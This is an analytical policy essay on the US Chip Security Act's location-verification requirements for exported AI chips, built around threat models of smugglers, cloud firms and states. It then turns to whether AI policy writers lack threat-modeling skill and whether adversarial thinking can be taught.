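Officials who license the export of an AI chip have few ways of knowing where it is a year later. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exporters to use a mechanism that reveals such a diversion. Much of the debate about the bill is over whether the technology works, which depends on who is trying to defeat it.

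### The proposal

Eight members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced the bill in May 2025. It would have required makers such as Nvidia to add location-verification technology to their chips before exporting them, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). According to the original text, published by the House China Select Committee, exporters could also benefit, because officials who can detect smuggling can relax some controls and let partner countries receive larger shipments with less delay.

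Supporters consider the technology ready. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that companies have used signal delays to locate devices for many years, at low cost. CNAS lists country-level location checks among the measures that could be introduced immediately. O'Gara and colleagues expect chip owners to benefit too, because they could cheaply prove that they still have their chips, and the US would have less reason to extend its controls to third countries.

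The bill has loosened since then. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, in a version that no longer forced companies to install tracking technology, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In June its lead sponsor offered a similar text for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Under Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could accept any of these mechanisms:

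- periodic audits or stocktakes at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements by a company with American headquarters, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it still has all its chips;
- "pings", in which a trusted server exchanges messages with the chip and times the reply;
- anything else that demonstrates "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and could waive them if they burdened American competitiveness too much. The requirement would take effect within a year of enactment, compared with 180 days in the 2025 version.

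By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the final defence package, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law. The final text was still unpublished, but the sources described only minimal changes, so the June version is a reasonable guide.

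### The objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Foster has nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

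Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the US must use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The software assesses location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

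This is evidence that location checks are feasible for customers who cooperate, but it is much weaker evidence about customers who don't. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's own server collects the readings and sends them to Nvidia, and that only the two newest chip generations get a cryptographic check of the hardware. Nvidia gave no timetable and did not explain exactly how it would establish location during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing.

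Nvidia has also demanded "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, replies that the bill explicitly forbids these. The June text is weaker, providing that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a kill switch (a way to disable a chip remotely). This clause doesn't ban kill switches, and it preserves the department's other enforcement powers.

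The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, objects that adversaries can easily fake a device's self-reported location and that delay-based methods are often unreliable for finding a precise position. Both points are fair, but an export rule only needs to establish which country a chip is in, which is harder the closer the chip is to a border.

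### What a delay can prove

A threat model for the bill starts with what the bill protects, the computing power of the exported chips. An attack succeeds if enough chips to matter end up running in a country of concern before officials can stop further deliveries. A single stolen chip would hardly defeat the policy, even though the check would have failed.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 5 ms later, the signal had at most 2.5 ms for each direction, so the chip is within about 500 km:

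maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Cables rarely run straight, and the chip takes time to compute its reply, so the true distance is usually much shorter. The operator can make the chip appear farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it appear closer, because no signal travels faster than light.

A cautious drafter would use the speed of radio signals in air, almost 300 km per millisecond, instead of the speed in fibre, because an adversary could use a private radio link to reply faster than fibre allows. At that speed, a 5 ms reply proves only that the chip is within 750 km. This estimate is less precise, but it doesn't assume that the adversary uses fibre.

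Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost province. At 300 km per millisecond, a signal would need about 13 ms to get there and back, so a faster reply to a server in Singapore can't have come from Hainan or the Chinese mainland. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, some 300 km from Singapore, could reply over fibre in 3 ms, which leaves about 10 ms for network delays.

Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A server there could rule out China only if a chip's reply arrived in under a millisecond, and ordinary network equipment can add that much delay by itself. The bill's flexibility is useful here, because a Vietnamese data centre would need a trusted server very close by, or the Secretary would have to rely on audits.

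A slow reply proves very little. A chip that replies in 30 ms could be up to 4,500 km from Singapore, a range that includes most of China, but it could also be in Malaysia on a congested line. Officials can't rule out smuggling when a reply is slow, but they can't treat the delay as evidence of it either.

The Foundation for American Innovation describes a system with a dozen or more servers in different places. The delay in each reply from the chip defines a circle around a server, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. This works as long as the system treats every delay as an upper limit on distance. If it instead estimates a position from the delays, an operator can falsify the estimate by holding back some replies longer than others.

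### Whose reply is it?

The calculation assumes that the reply came from the chip. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by ASF and GeoComply, describes the usual solution, though GeoComply has an interest as a seller of location checks. The chip contains a private key, a secret number that should never leave it. The server sends a challenge, the chip signs it with the key, and the server verifies the signature. If every challenge is new, nobody can prepare the answers in advance.

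Suppose a smuggler has moved a chip to Shenzhen and left a small computer in Singapore to respond in its place. If that computer has to forward each challenge to the chip, the extra distance lengthens the delay and reveals the move. If it has a copy of the chip's key, it can sign the challenge itself and reply within a millisecond. The delay measures the distance to the key, so it shows where the chip is only if nobody has copied the key from the chip.

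Trusted execution environments and similar components are designed to protect such secrets. Their manufacturers generally exclude sophisticated physical attacks from their threat models, but under an export rule the suspect has physical access to the machine.

Three academic papers showed in 2025 that some of these attacks cost less than $1,000. *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues) used about $50 of equipment to break the protection that Intel and AMD processors give to data in use. *WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues) extracted the key that an Intel server uses to prove it is genuine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) did the same to newer Intel and AMD systems, and showed that the stolen keys undermined the assurances of Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects work on its AI chips. Intel and AMD responded that such physical attacks were outside their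 products' threat models.

These results show that, contrary to a common reassurance, a physical attack doesn't always need a state's laboratory. They don't prove that a location check would fail. The researchers took keys from Intel and AMD processors, not the identity key of an AI chip, and the prices cover equipment but not years of training.

What matters to a smuggler is the cost per chip. Suppose specialists could copy a key for $500 of labour, and each chip sold in China for $10,000 above the lawful price (both figures are invented). Copying the keys of all 2,400 chips from the Malaysian case would cost $1.2 million and protect a premium of $24 million. To remove the profit in this example, the designer would have to make copying a key cost more than $10,000 for every chip.

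Huizenga's text would require the Commerce Department to estimate the cost of tampering with chips "at-scale" and to support work on updating "vulnerability and threat models". The assessment would be due two years after enactment, a year after exporters had to start using the mechanisms. The text also does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip, so better protection for the key would depend largely on what manufacturers chose to build.

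### Three adversaries

The table applies the check to three adversaries who might want exported chips in the wrong place. It assumes the strictest option in the bill, weekly pings with signed replies.

| | Smuggling ring | Large cloud firm | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Profit on resale | Revenue from customers it may not supply | Computing power for national and military projects |
| Budget | Deals above $100 million; a few thousand dollars for a shell company | Millions, weighed against its future supply of chips | Enough for years of laboratory work |
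| Access | Has the servers from delivery onwards | Runs the building, the network and the servers | Has smuggled chips, laboratories and control of its own borders |
| Could plausibly defeat | Written statements, announced audits, any check that ends when someone pulls the plug | Readings from software on its own servers; stock records | The secrecy of keys, on some chips or on a whole model |
| What the check still shows | Which buyer's chips went silent, and when | That the chips answering are in the permitted region | Silence from chips whose keys are still secret |

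If the 2,400 chips in Malaysia had been pinged, the server would have received 2,400 good replies each week and then none. The chips would have kept working in China, since nothing in the bill would switch them off. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill, under which a chip would need a verified licence before it could connect. Until something like that passes, missing replies are useful only if they lead to consequences for the buyer. But a shell company can disappear, and CNAS estimates that setting up another takes hours or days.

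A smuggling ring can also avoid the check. Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States, so an American buyer may receive chips with no mechanism enabled. A broker who then ships them abroad under false paperwork is already ignoring the export rules and will ignore the mechanism requirement too. Manufacturers could close that gap by enabling the mechanism on every chip they sell, but the bill doesn't require them to.

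A large firm has more to lose than a small one, but it can hide missing chips more easily. A firm that runs 20,000 chips and scraps 5% of them a year disposes of 1,000. Another 200 falsely listed as scrapped would hardly stand out, so an inspector needs to see the broken chips as well as the working ones. The firm's weak point is its staff, because many of them would have to know. The Senate has passed a separate bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. An employee could receive up to $3 million from a $10 million fine.

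The firm can also rent its chips to a Chinese developer over the internet and answer every ping honestly. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a rule the Commerce Department issued that month against such arrangements. The department also added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies that month. Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. A location check doesn't help enforce the rental rule, for which officials would need customer records.

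The state is the only adversary in the table likely to have the skill and patience of an OC4 or OC5 operation. If it can copy keys reliably, it can make chips appear to be wherever it has someone to plug in a small computer. It might not bother, because it can also run smuggled chips on a closed network, where they won't respond to the check. A penalty on the Malaysian buyer would then raise the price of the next shipment but wouldn't recover the chips already smuggled.

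### Silence and inspections

Chips also stop reporting for innocent reasons. Suppose that 100,000 chips are supposed to report weekly and that repairs or network faults silence 1% of them in any given week. If a smuggling ring has just taken 200 chips, officials see 1,200 silent chips, of which only one in six is smuggled. If they wait 14 days and all but 100 of the innocent chips start reporting again, two-thirds of those still silent are smuggled. Waiting gives the ring a two-week head start, but officials couldn't have disabled the chips anyway.

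Officials need to be told when a check fails. The version that passed committee in March required exporters to report any chip that the mechanism could no longer verify, including evidence of tampering. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" that duty. If the Secretary left it out, an exporter could run the check, get no response from 2,400 chips, and tell no one without breaking any reporting rule under the Act.

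Inspections must also be unannounced. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, rightly notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the word "periodic" would allow audits on dates the owner knows in advance. An owner with notice can borrow chips for the day or remove whatever shouldn't be there.

Inspectors on a surprise visit can check a random sample instead of counting every chip. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips and has sold a tenth of them. If an inspector picks 30 of the declared chips at random, the chance that all 30 are still there is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so she has a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner has sold only 1%, checking 30 chips gives her a 26% chance, and she needs to check about 300 for a 95% chance. She has to test the chips themselves, since smugglers have copied serial numbers onto dummies. A signed reply from a chip is not enough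 if someone could have copied the key, but she can also time the chip on a large calculation, which a dummy can't finish as fast as a real AI chip.

This kind of inspection costs more than Congress has been told to expect. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), estimated that the bill would require $12 million over 2026–2031 and ten extra staff, who would finalise regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports. If an overseas visit costs $15,000, 300 visits a year would cost $4.5 million, more than twice the $2 million the office budgeted for most years. The office also expected very few additional people to face penalties.

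### The paragraph before and after

A drafter who started from the 2025 proposal, without a threat model, might write:

> Within 180 days, every advanced AI chip exported from the United States must contain a secure location-verification mechanism. This will ensure that American chips stay in authorised countries and out of the hands of foreign adversaries. Exporters must promptly report any diversion they discover.

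With the threat model, the same paragraph might become:

> Every data-centre AI chip exported under licence must answer a new signed challenge from an approved server at least once a week. An answer within the time limit for its destination shows that the chip's key was outside any country of concern at that moment. Exporters must report any chip that has not answered for 14 days, and the owner then has 14 days to show it to an inspector, working or broken. Inspectors will visit without notice, choose chips at random, and test their keys and computing speed. Before delivery, the buyer must deposit 60% of the price for four years, and forfeits the share for any chip it cannot produce. We expect these measures to make smuggling licensed chips unprofitable for criminal groups and to deter commercial firms. They will not find chips exported without a licence, stop a smuggled chip from working,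 show who is using a chip remotely, or reliably detect a state that can copy keys. The Department will estimate the cost of copying a key for each chip model before the rule takes effect and every year afterwards. If the cost for a model falls below $10,000 per chip, the Department will rely on inspections for that model.

The claim has narrowed from keeping chips away from all foreign adversaries to locating a key at one moment. A minister who reads the narrower claim knows that it deals mainly with smugglers and firms, and that stopping a state or a remote customer will take other measures. An engineer can also test it, which was impossible with the original claim because "secure" did not specify against whom.

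The first version required no inspections because it treated the mechanism as the whole safeguard. In the second, inspectors use the pings to decide where to look, and inspections cover cases where the pings are wrong. Exporters must also now report when a chip doesn't respond, which they can't help noticing. Under the first version, they could avoid reporting a diversion by not looking for one.

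The deposit replaces a penalty that the first version didn't mention. The smuggled shipment considered earlier cost $10 million and was worth $15 million in China. With a 5% chance of detection, it would take a $100 million fine to cancel the $5 million gain, and a shell company would never pay it. If the owner has to produce every silent chip, detection is close to certain, and losing a $6 million deposit is enough, because the ring would have spent $16 million on chips it can sell for $15 million.

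The deposit would also cost honest buyers money. At 8% interest, tying up $6 million costs $480,000 a year, or nearly 5% of the shipment's price, and some buyers would switch to another country's chipmakers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the recent rental rules already imposed a new layer of compliance on customers who had passed every background check. He said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval. The Department could build on that willingness by lowering the deposit for buyers whose chips have responded reliably for a year, though a patient smuggler would behave well for a year to qualify.

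## Is this the skill AI policy writers most often lack?

The claim that threat modeling is the security skill AI policy writers most often lack depends on five premises:

1. Many AI rules will bind people or companies that have a reason to evade them.
2. Policy texts often fail to name an adversary.
3. This omission makes the proposals worse.
4. It is more common than other gaps in security knowledge, such as ignorance of cryptography or hardware.
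5. Policy writers need the skill themselves and can't leave it to specialists.

Someone could accept the first three and still think policy writers should learn how chips work instead, or hire a security engineer and learn neither.

### Which rules give people a reason to cheat

Organised groups have already evaded export controls on chips, and a ban on large training runs would give developers a strong motive to evade it too. Scholars of regulation also recognise the problem of evasion. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) note that excessive rules can lead companies to move to a laxer country or design around the wording of the rules.

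But many AI policies don't restrict anybody. Carvão and colleagues distinguish policies that restrict activities from those that enable them, for instance through incentives. Industrial policy is the largest category in their analysis, with 28 documents, compared with 20 on safety and security. An agency that has to train its own staff in AI gains little by faking the training. A research grant may attract fraud, but ordinary auditors know how to look for it.

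The premise therefore holds for export controls, licences, compute thresholds and treaties, but not for AI policy as a whole. A measure of how often writers leave out the adversary should cover only rules that someone would gain by evading. Otherwise it would wrongly count policies that don't need a threat model, such as a training scheme for civil servants, as failures.

### How often the adversary is missing

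Ansari reviewed writing on compute governance from 2022 to 2026 and judged that work on hardware mechanisms comes "almost entirely" from policy researchers, legal scholars and political scientists who don't engage with the technology in detail. Ansari says these writers mention kill switches and trusted execution environments without assessing which attackers the mechanisms could withstand. They also often fail to divide adversaries into tiers, and treat "tamper-proof" as something a chip either is or isn't.

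This is a reviewer's assessment, and Ansari doesn't report how many papers had the fault, so "often" could mean 40% of them or 90%. An author's profession is also a poor guide to whether a paper describes an adversary such as a smuggler.

Several policy papers, including ones from CNAS and RAND, do specify the adversaries they consider. The paper by O'Gara and colleagues, which grew out of an August 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy, discusses possible attacks on each of its four main mechanisms and considers attackers up to the level of states.

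Some laws include partial threat modeling. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) points out that Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names some threat models. They include poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and evasion, in which an attacker gives a finished model inputs designed to fool it. Both are methods of attack, so a company applying the article still has to work out who would use them and with what resources.

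*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on American texts. It examines how 684 enacted and proposed federal documents covered 24 AI risks. System security was among the risks they addressed more often, but most documents that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described clear measures against it.

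A few sentences are rarely enough to describe an attacker's goals, access and budget, so these results make the second premise more plausible. They don't establish it, because Hung and colleagues didn't record whether a document named an adversary. A bill could earn their top score with a page of detailed security procedures and never mention whom the procedures should stop.

### Whether the omission does harm

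Ansari argues that proposals which ignore adversaries will either fail in use or create a false sense of security that delays better ones. False security can do more harm, because a government that trusts a broken location check may rely on it to allow larger shipments, while one that knows the check has failed will look for a replacement.

*Position* (2024), a paper on the need for technical talent in AI governance, likewise warns that a shortage of expertise could make regulation counterproductive. Neither work measures this harm, but the distillation loophole and the copied chip keys show how it can arise.

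Comparing laws that name an adversary with laws that don't wouldn't show how much the threat model matters, because drafters who write one probably also have more time and better technical advice. An experiment could isolate the threat model's effect. Researchers could take 30 proposals that name no adversary and have a security engineer write a threat model for each and revise the rule to address it. They would then remove the threat models and give the old and new rules to other engineers, who would have an afternoon to find ways around each one. If the revised rules were just as easy to evade, leaving out a threat model would matter much less than Ansari thinks.

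A bill can also leave out the adversary for a respectable reason. Legislators often set the aim and let an agency work out the details, which can include the threat model. This works if the agency still has the power, money and time to act on what it finds. The Chip Security Act shows the risk, because the Commerce Department's study of tampering would arrive only after the rule had taken effect.

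### What else policy writers don't know

The word "most" in the claim requires a comparison with other gaps, and the available surveys of skills and hiring don't make one.

| Source | Whom or what it covers | Main finding on skills | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS Research | 23 interviews in late 2025 | Governance candidates lack policy context and government experience | Few of the interviews concerned governance |
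| Barnes | 38 leaders of AI safety organisations | Chiefs of staff and people with policy experience are hard to find | The published summary lists no security skills |
| Zurek | 3,654 job postings, 2023–2026 | 24.4% ask for policy skills and 18.7% for information security | Puts all security skills under one label |
| IAPP | More than 670 people, mostly asked about their own organisations | 49% cite poor understanding of AI and its underlying technologies | Covers corporate compliance more than policy writing |

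MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, found that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs don't understand how government works. They may not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a similar shortage of policy experience, along with shortages of Mandarin speakers and of European citizens who know about AI. If these employers are right, the most common gap among people who want to write AI policy may be unrelated to security.

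The evidence from job postings is slightly different. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* analyses the skill labels on three years of postings from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Nearly half of the postings at AI companies listed information security. Across all employers, the common skill combinations listed include policy with research and policy with management, but not policy with information security. The rarest pair on that list appears in 104 postings, so if the list is complete, fewer than 12% of the 890 policy postings also listed security skills.

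That figure could mean that employers have found policy staff can do without security skills because colleagues supply them, or that employers haven't realised policy staff need them. The labels also record only the main skills for each job, and an advertisement describes what an employer wants, so it can't show which skills applicants lack.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, surveyed its field in spring 2024 for its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. Respondents were as likely to cite poor understanding of compliance duties as poor understanding of the technology. *Some talent needs in AI governance*, an interview study of people hiring in AI governance, is more relevant to the question. It lists hardware and information security as useful subjects for researchers and "AI threat models" as useful knowledge for people developing policy, but it doesn't rank them. "AI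 threat models" probably refers to scenarios in which AI causes a disaster, so even a ranking might not have helped.

Specialists in AI security don't put threat modeling first either. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists it as one of four priority areas for keeping AI agents under human control. The paper also recommends formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system has a certain property, and describes the areas as complementary.

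Ansari's criticism also supports a rival answer, because three of its four complaints concern ignorance of hardware engineering. Ansari faults policy writers for failing to assess whether a mechanism can be built, what it would cost, how long it would take and what threat model it should meet. A writer could identify every adversary correctly and still propose a chip that nobody knows how to make. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* adds that policymakers often lack the information to judge whether a measure would work, and that the tools for carrying it out are often missing.

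Governments could collect better evidence about their own staff. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) divides experts in AI security into eight categories, including separate ones for hardware and adversarial defence, and LawAI recommends that federal agencies take stock of their expertise. Such an inventory could show whether a department has more people who understand chips than people who understand attackers. Until someone produces such a comparison, the claim that threat modeling is the skill AI policy writers most often lack is unproven.

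### A count that would test the claim

A direct test would sample AI policy proposals and record what each one states about its adversaries. Researchers could adapt the scoring method from Hung and colleagues, which gives a document 1 if it doesn't mention a risk, 2 if it mentions the risk briefly and 3 if it clearly describes the measures against it. For threat models, the same scale could apply to five items. The table's example is a proposal that cloud companies verify their customers' identities.

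| Item | Would score 2 | Would score 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | "Malicious actors" | A developer that rents chips under several company names |
| Capability | "Sophisticated" | Can set up shell companies and divide a training run among providers |
| Budget | "Well-resourced" | Will spend up to $2 million on hiding one run |
| Motive | "To avoid oversight" | To avoid a six-month wait for a licence |
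| Scope | "No system is perfect" | The rule will not catch developers that own their data centres |

Hung and colleagues also have a useful rule for borderline cases. A document that describes an oversight system counts as covering "governance failure" only if it explains how that system might fail. Researchers could similarly count the word "adversary" only if the text gives some idea of what the adversary would do.

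The sample could combine papers from think tanks and universities with bills from the public archive that Hung and colleagues used. It would exclude proposals that nobody would gain by evading. If 60% of 200 proposals named no adversary, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. Two people should score each text independently, since they may disagree about what counts as a brief mention.

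Language models could extend the count to thousands of documents if used carefully. The project behind Hung and colleagues' data compared several models with expert reviewers on six documents before using the best model to score the rest. Six documents is a small trial for a new set of questions. Carvão and colleagues warn that commercial models' assessments of policy vary with the prompt and the model. Their own instrument scores proposals on five attributes, including national security and antitrust, but not on whether the text names an opponent.

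To find out whether policy writers lack this skill more often than any other, specialists would have to check the same proposals for other gaps. A cryptographer, for example, would look for mistaken claims about what a signature proves, and a chip engineer for mechanisms that don't exist. The result could depend on whether the researchers counted mistakes or calculated failure rates. Suppose that 120 of the 200 proposals name no adversary, and that 40 of the 200 rely on cryptography, with 30 of those getting it wrong. Missing adversaries are then four times as common as cryptographic mistakes. But 75% of the proposals that needed cryptography got it wrong, while 60% of those that needed to name an adversary failed to. The counts are more useful to someone planning a general course for policy writers, and the rates to someone hiring a team to write rules for chips.

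A missing threat model doesn't prove that the writer lacks the skill. An editor may have cut it for length, or a minister may have objected to publishing a list of the rule's weaknesses. The researchers should therefore interview some writers and ask who would try to defeat their proposals, and how. Writers who answer well already have the skill, so they need a better template rather than a course.

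### Leaving threat models to specialists

Policy writers could leave security work to specialists, as health ministers leave the design of clinical trials to researchers. Joseph McNamara, a nurse practitioner who also searches networks for intruders at US Army Cyber Command, argues in *Threat hunters think about AI risk differently* that privacy professionals don't all need to think like threat hunters, as long as governance programmes include people who do.

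Relying on specialists has advantages beyond convenience. A think tank with 20 policy writers could give each of them 100 hours of security training, or spend the same 2,000 hours of salary on a security engineer for about a year. The engineer would know which attacks take little money or effort this year, while the writers would forget much of their course before they needed it. The training might also make the writers confident enough to stop asking for help. If the interviews by MATS Research are right about what governance candidates lack, the writers would gain more from spending those 100 hours in a congressional office.

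This kind of collaboration has also worked in practice. The paper by O'Gara and colleagues describes attacks better than most policy writers could alone because people who break hardware for a living helped write it. The IAPP likewise finds that larger companies can split AI governance work among several roles, while small ones look for one person who can do everything.

Relying on specialists is difficult because somebody has to call them in. McNamara wants security staff involved while an organisation is still choosing and planning a system, not only after something has gone wrong. The person who decides whether to invite them during planning usually has no security training. If a drafter believes that a signed location report proves where a chip is, they have no reason to ask an engineer about it.

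Specialists also need a well-defined question. The interviews in *Some talent needs in AI governance* suggest that technical work is hard to contract out when clarifying the question is part of the job. "Is this chip secure?" needs clarifying, because the engineer will ask against whom and for how long. The engineer can estimate that copying a key costs $500, but only the policymaker can decide whether the rule has to stop a state or just a smuggling ring, and whether the public would accept the loss of 200 chips a year. Filling in the rows for the thing protected and the attacks out of scope means making political choices, even if an engineer does it.

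The writer then has to understand the answer. Suppose a consultant reports that a chip "resists attack by criminal groups, excluding physical access". A writer who doesn't notice the exclusion might put that rating into an export rule, where it would be no help against a smuggler who has the chip in hand. Rescorla, a security engineer who writes for policymakers, says it is difficult to tell measures that are likely to work from those that are ineffective or even harmful.

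If a policy writer can't judge a technical answer, whoever supplies it gains influence over the policy. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) makes this argument about institutions that can't check technical claims themselves. Carvão and colleagues describe how regulated companies can come to dominate their regulators without corruption, partly because the companies know more. A chipmaker asked to write the threat model for its own product might, in good faith, leave out the attacks that would be most expensive to prevent.

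The fifth premise is therefore right in a limited form. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024) similarly argues, about AI in general, that legislators can rely on experts but should have a minimal understanding of their own. For threat modeling, policy writers need at least to be able to write a first draft, see which rows need an expert, and notice when the expert's answer covers a different attacker. They don't need to know how to extract a key from a processor, or what that costs this year.

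### Inflated threats and easy vetoes

A little training could also do harm if it taught people to see attackers everywhere. Someone who has just learned about data poisoning may worry that a foreign intelligence service will corrupt a hospital's appointment system. A patient who exaggerates his symptoms to get an earlier appointment is a much more likely adversary, and he needs no technical skill. An amateur who lists both threats without considering each attacker's motive and budget may spend the hospital's money on the wrong one.

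Experts have exaggerated threats too. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) found that research on attacks against AI concentrated on a few types that may not reflect plausible real-world attacks. One of these is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that a model misreads it. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* concluded that all six kinds of attack it studied were possible in practice, but only a small share of the settings in its survey were vulnerable to them.

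Those findings are from 2023, and many AI systems now read email, browse the web and act on what they find. Rescorla wrote in July 2026 that an AI system's behaviour becomes untrustworthy whenever it takes in third-party material. The share of vulnerable systems may have risen a great deal since 2023. Amateurs can therefore underestimate threats as well as exaggerate them. For example, anyone who assumed that only a state laboratory could extract keys from a server underestimated that threat. The best protection against both mistakes is to fill in the budget and motive rows and ask a specialist to check the figures.

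Another worry is that people will use threat models to block any measure that isn't perfect. Almost every safeguard has a weakness, so an opponent who finds one can claim that the proposal is useless. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) answers that no governance mechanism is invulnerable, and that door locks are necessary even though they don't prevent every burglary.

Whether the comparison with door locks works depends on what the rule protects. Suppose smugglers try to move 100,000 chips and a location check stops nine out of ten. The buyers still get 10,000, but that is far less computing power than they wanted, so the check could be justified. The same success rate could be too low for a safeguard against stealing a model's weights, because one successful thief can copy them for everybody else.

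Opponents of a rule may also describe real attacks out of self-interest. A trade association that lists five ways to defeat a reporting duty could be right about all five even if it mainly wants to avoid the paperwork. Drafters can ask the association who could carry out each attack, what resources it would take, and how much of the harm the rule would still prevent. If only states with their own chip laboratories could evade the duty, drafters can put those states out of scope and keep the rule for everyone else.

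## Can adversarial thinking be taught? What the studies found

Asking policy writers to draft their own threat models makes sense only if they can learn to think about an opponent. In a 2013 editorial on university cybersecurity courses, the computer scientist Fred Schneider asked whether anyone can teach adversarial thinking, or whether it is "an innate skill that only some can develop". He added that nobody knew and that few researchers were trying to find out. The security writer Bruce Schneier has also wondered how much of it is innate.

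Several researchers have since examined whether adversarial thinking can be taught. Most studied computing students, and they measured quite different things, from how well a student predicts a thief's timing to whether a student remembers that children use headsets. It helps to know what each researcher counted as adversarial thinking before comparing their results.

### Thinking like a hacker

The usual definition of adversarial thinking is "thinking like a hacker". Young and Krishnamurthi (2021), in *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, object that someone then has to define a hacker. The definition also makes the ability sound like a fixed trait of certain people. They start instead from a 2017 set of curriculum guidelines, which describes a process of considering what an opposing force might do to prevent the desired result. Anyone can follow this process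 temporarily.

Young and Krishnamurthi loosen the definition further. They require only that a student imagine outcomes the system's builder didn't intend, even if there is no opponent. For example, a student who points out that a website rejects some people's real names is doing what they want to measure.

In *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, Hamman and Hopkinson (2016) keep the idea of thinking like a hacker but divide it into three parts. They use psychologist Robert Sternberg's theory that intelligence has analytical, creative and practical parts, and derive a learning outcome from each.

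| Part | What it is in a hacker | What a student should learn to do | Hamman and Hopkinson's view of the teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Technical knowledge | Understand network protocols, low-level programming and operating systems | Existing courses do this well |
| Creative | An unconventional view of systems | Spot unusual uses of software that an attacker could exploit | Many teachers try, with unknown success |
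| Practical | Strategic reasoning | Anticipate where, when and how hackers will attack and how they will avoid detection | Neglected, but promising |

Their example is an intruder whom Clifford Stoll tracked in the 1980s. The analytical part was the intruder's knowledge of the Unix operating system, which matched a professional administrator's. The creative part was seeing a new use for a popular text editor that let users send one another mail by moving files into each other's folders. He realised he could also "mail" a small program into the system's own folder, where the computer would run it and give him full control. The editor's developers had probably never considered this, because nobody has a legitimate reason to send mail to a system folder. The practical part was keeping his access by installing back doors and altering the logs.

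Hamman and Hopkinson warn that teaching adversarial thinking to students with little technical aptitude "could prove futile". That would be bad news for policy writers, but they inferred it from their definition of adversarial thinking and didn't test it. Their argument is also specific to hacking. The knowledge needed to evade a rule is often knowledge of the rule and the office that enforces it. A former customs official who knows which crates inspectors open has the analytical part of adversarial thinking needed for smuggling chips, even if she knows nothing about network protocols. She would still need an engineer to tell her whether someone can copy a chip's key.

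They are unsure about the creative part because an exercise in breaking things may develop a student's inventiveness or may only reveal who already had it. Hamman's textbook, *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, describes this part as "more likely to be caught than taught", but says people can acquire strategic thinking relatively easily.

### Guessing when the thief will strike

The evidence for that optimism comes from lessons in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students*, Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues (2017) tested students before and after two hours of these lessons. The students became better at anticipating what others would do, and the improvement was statistically significant.

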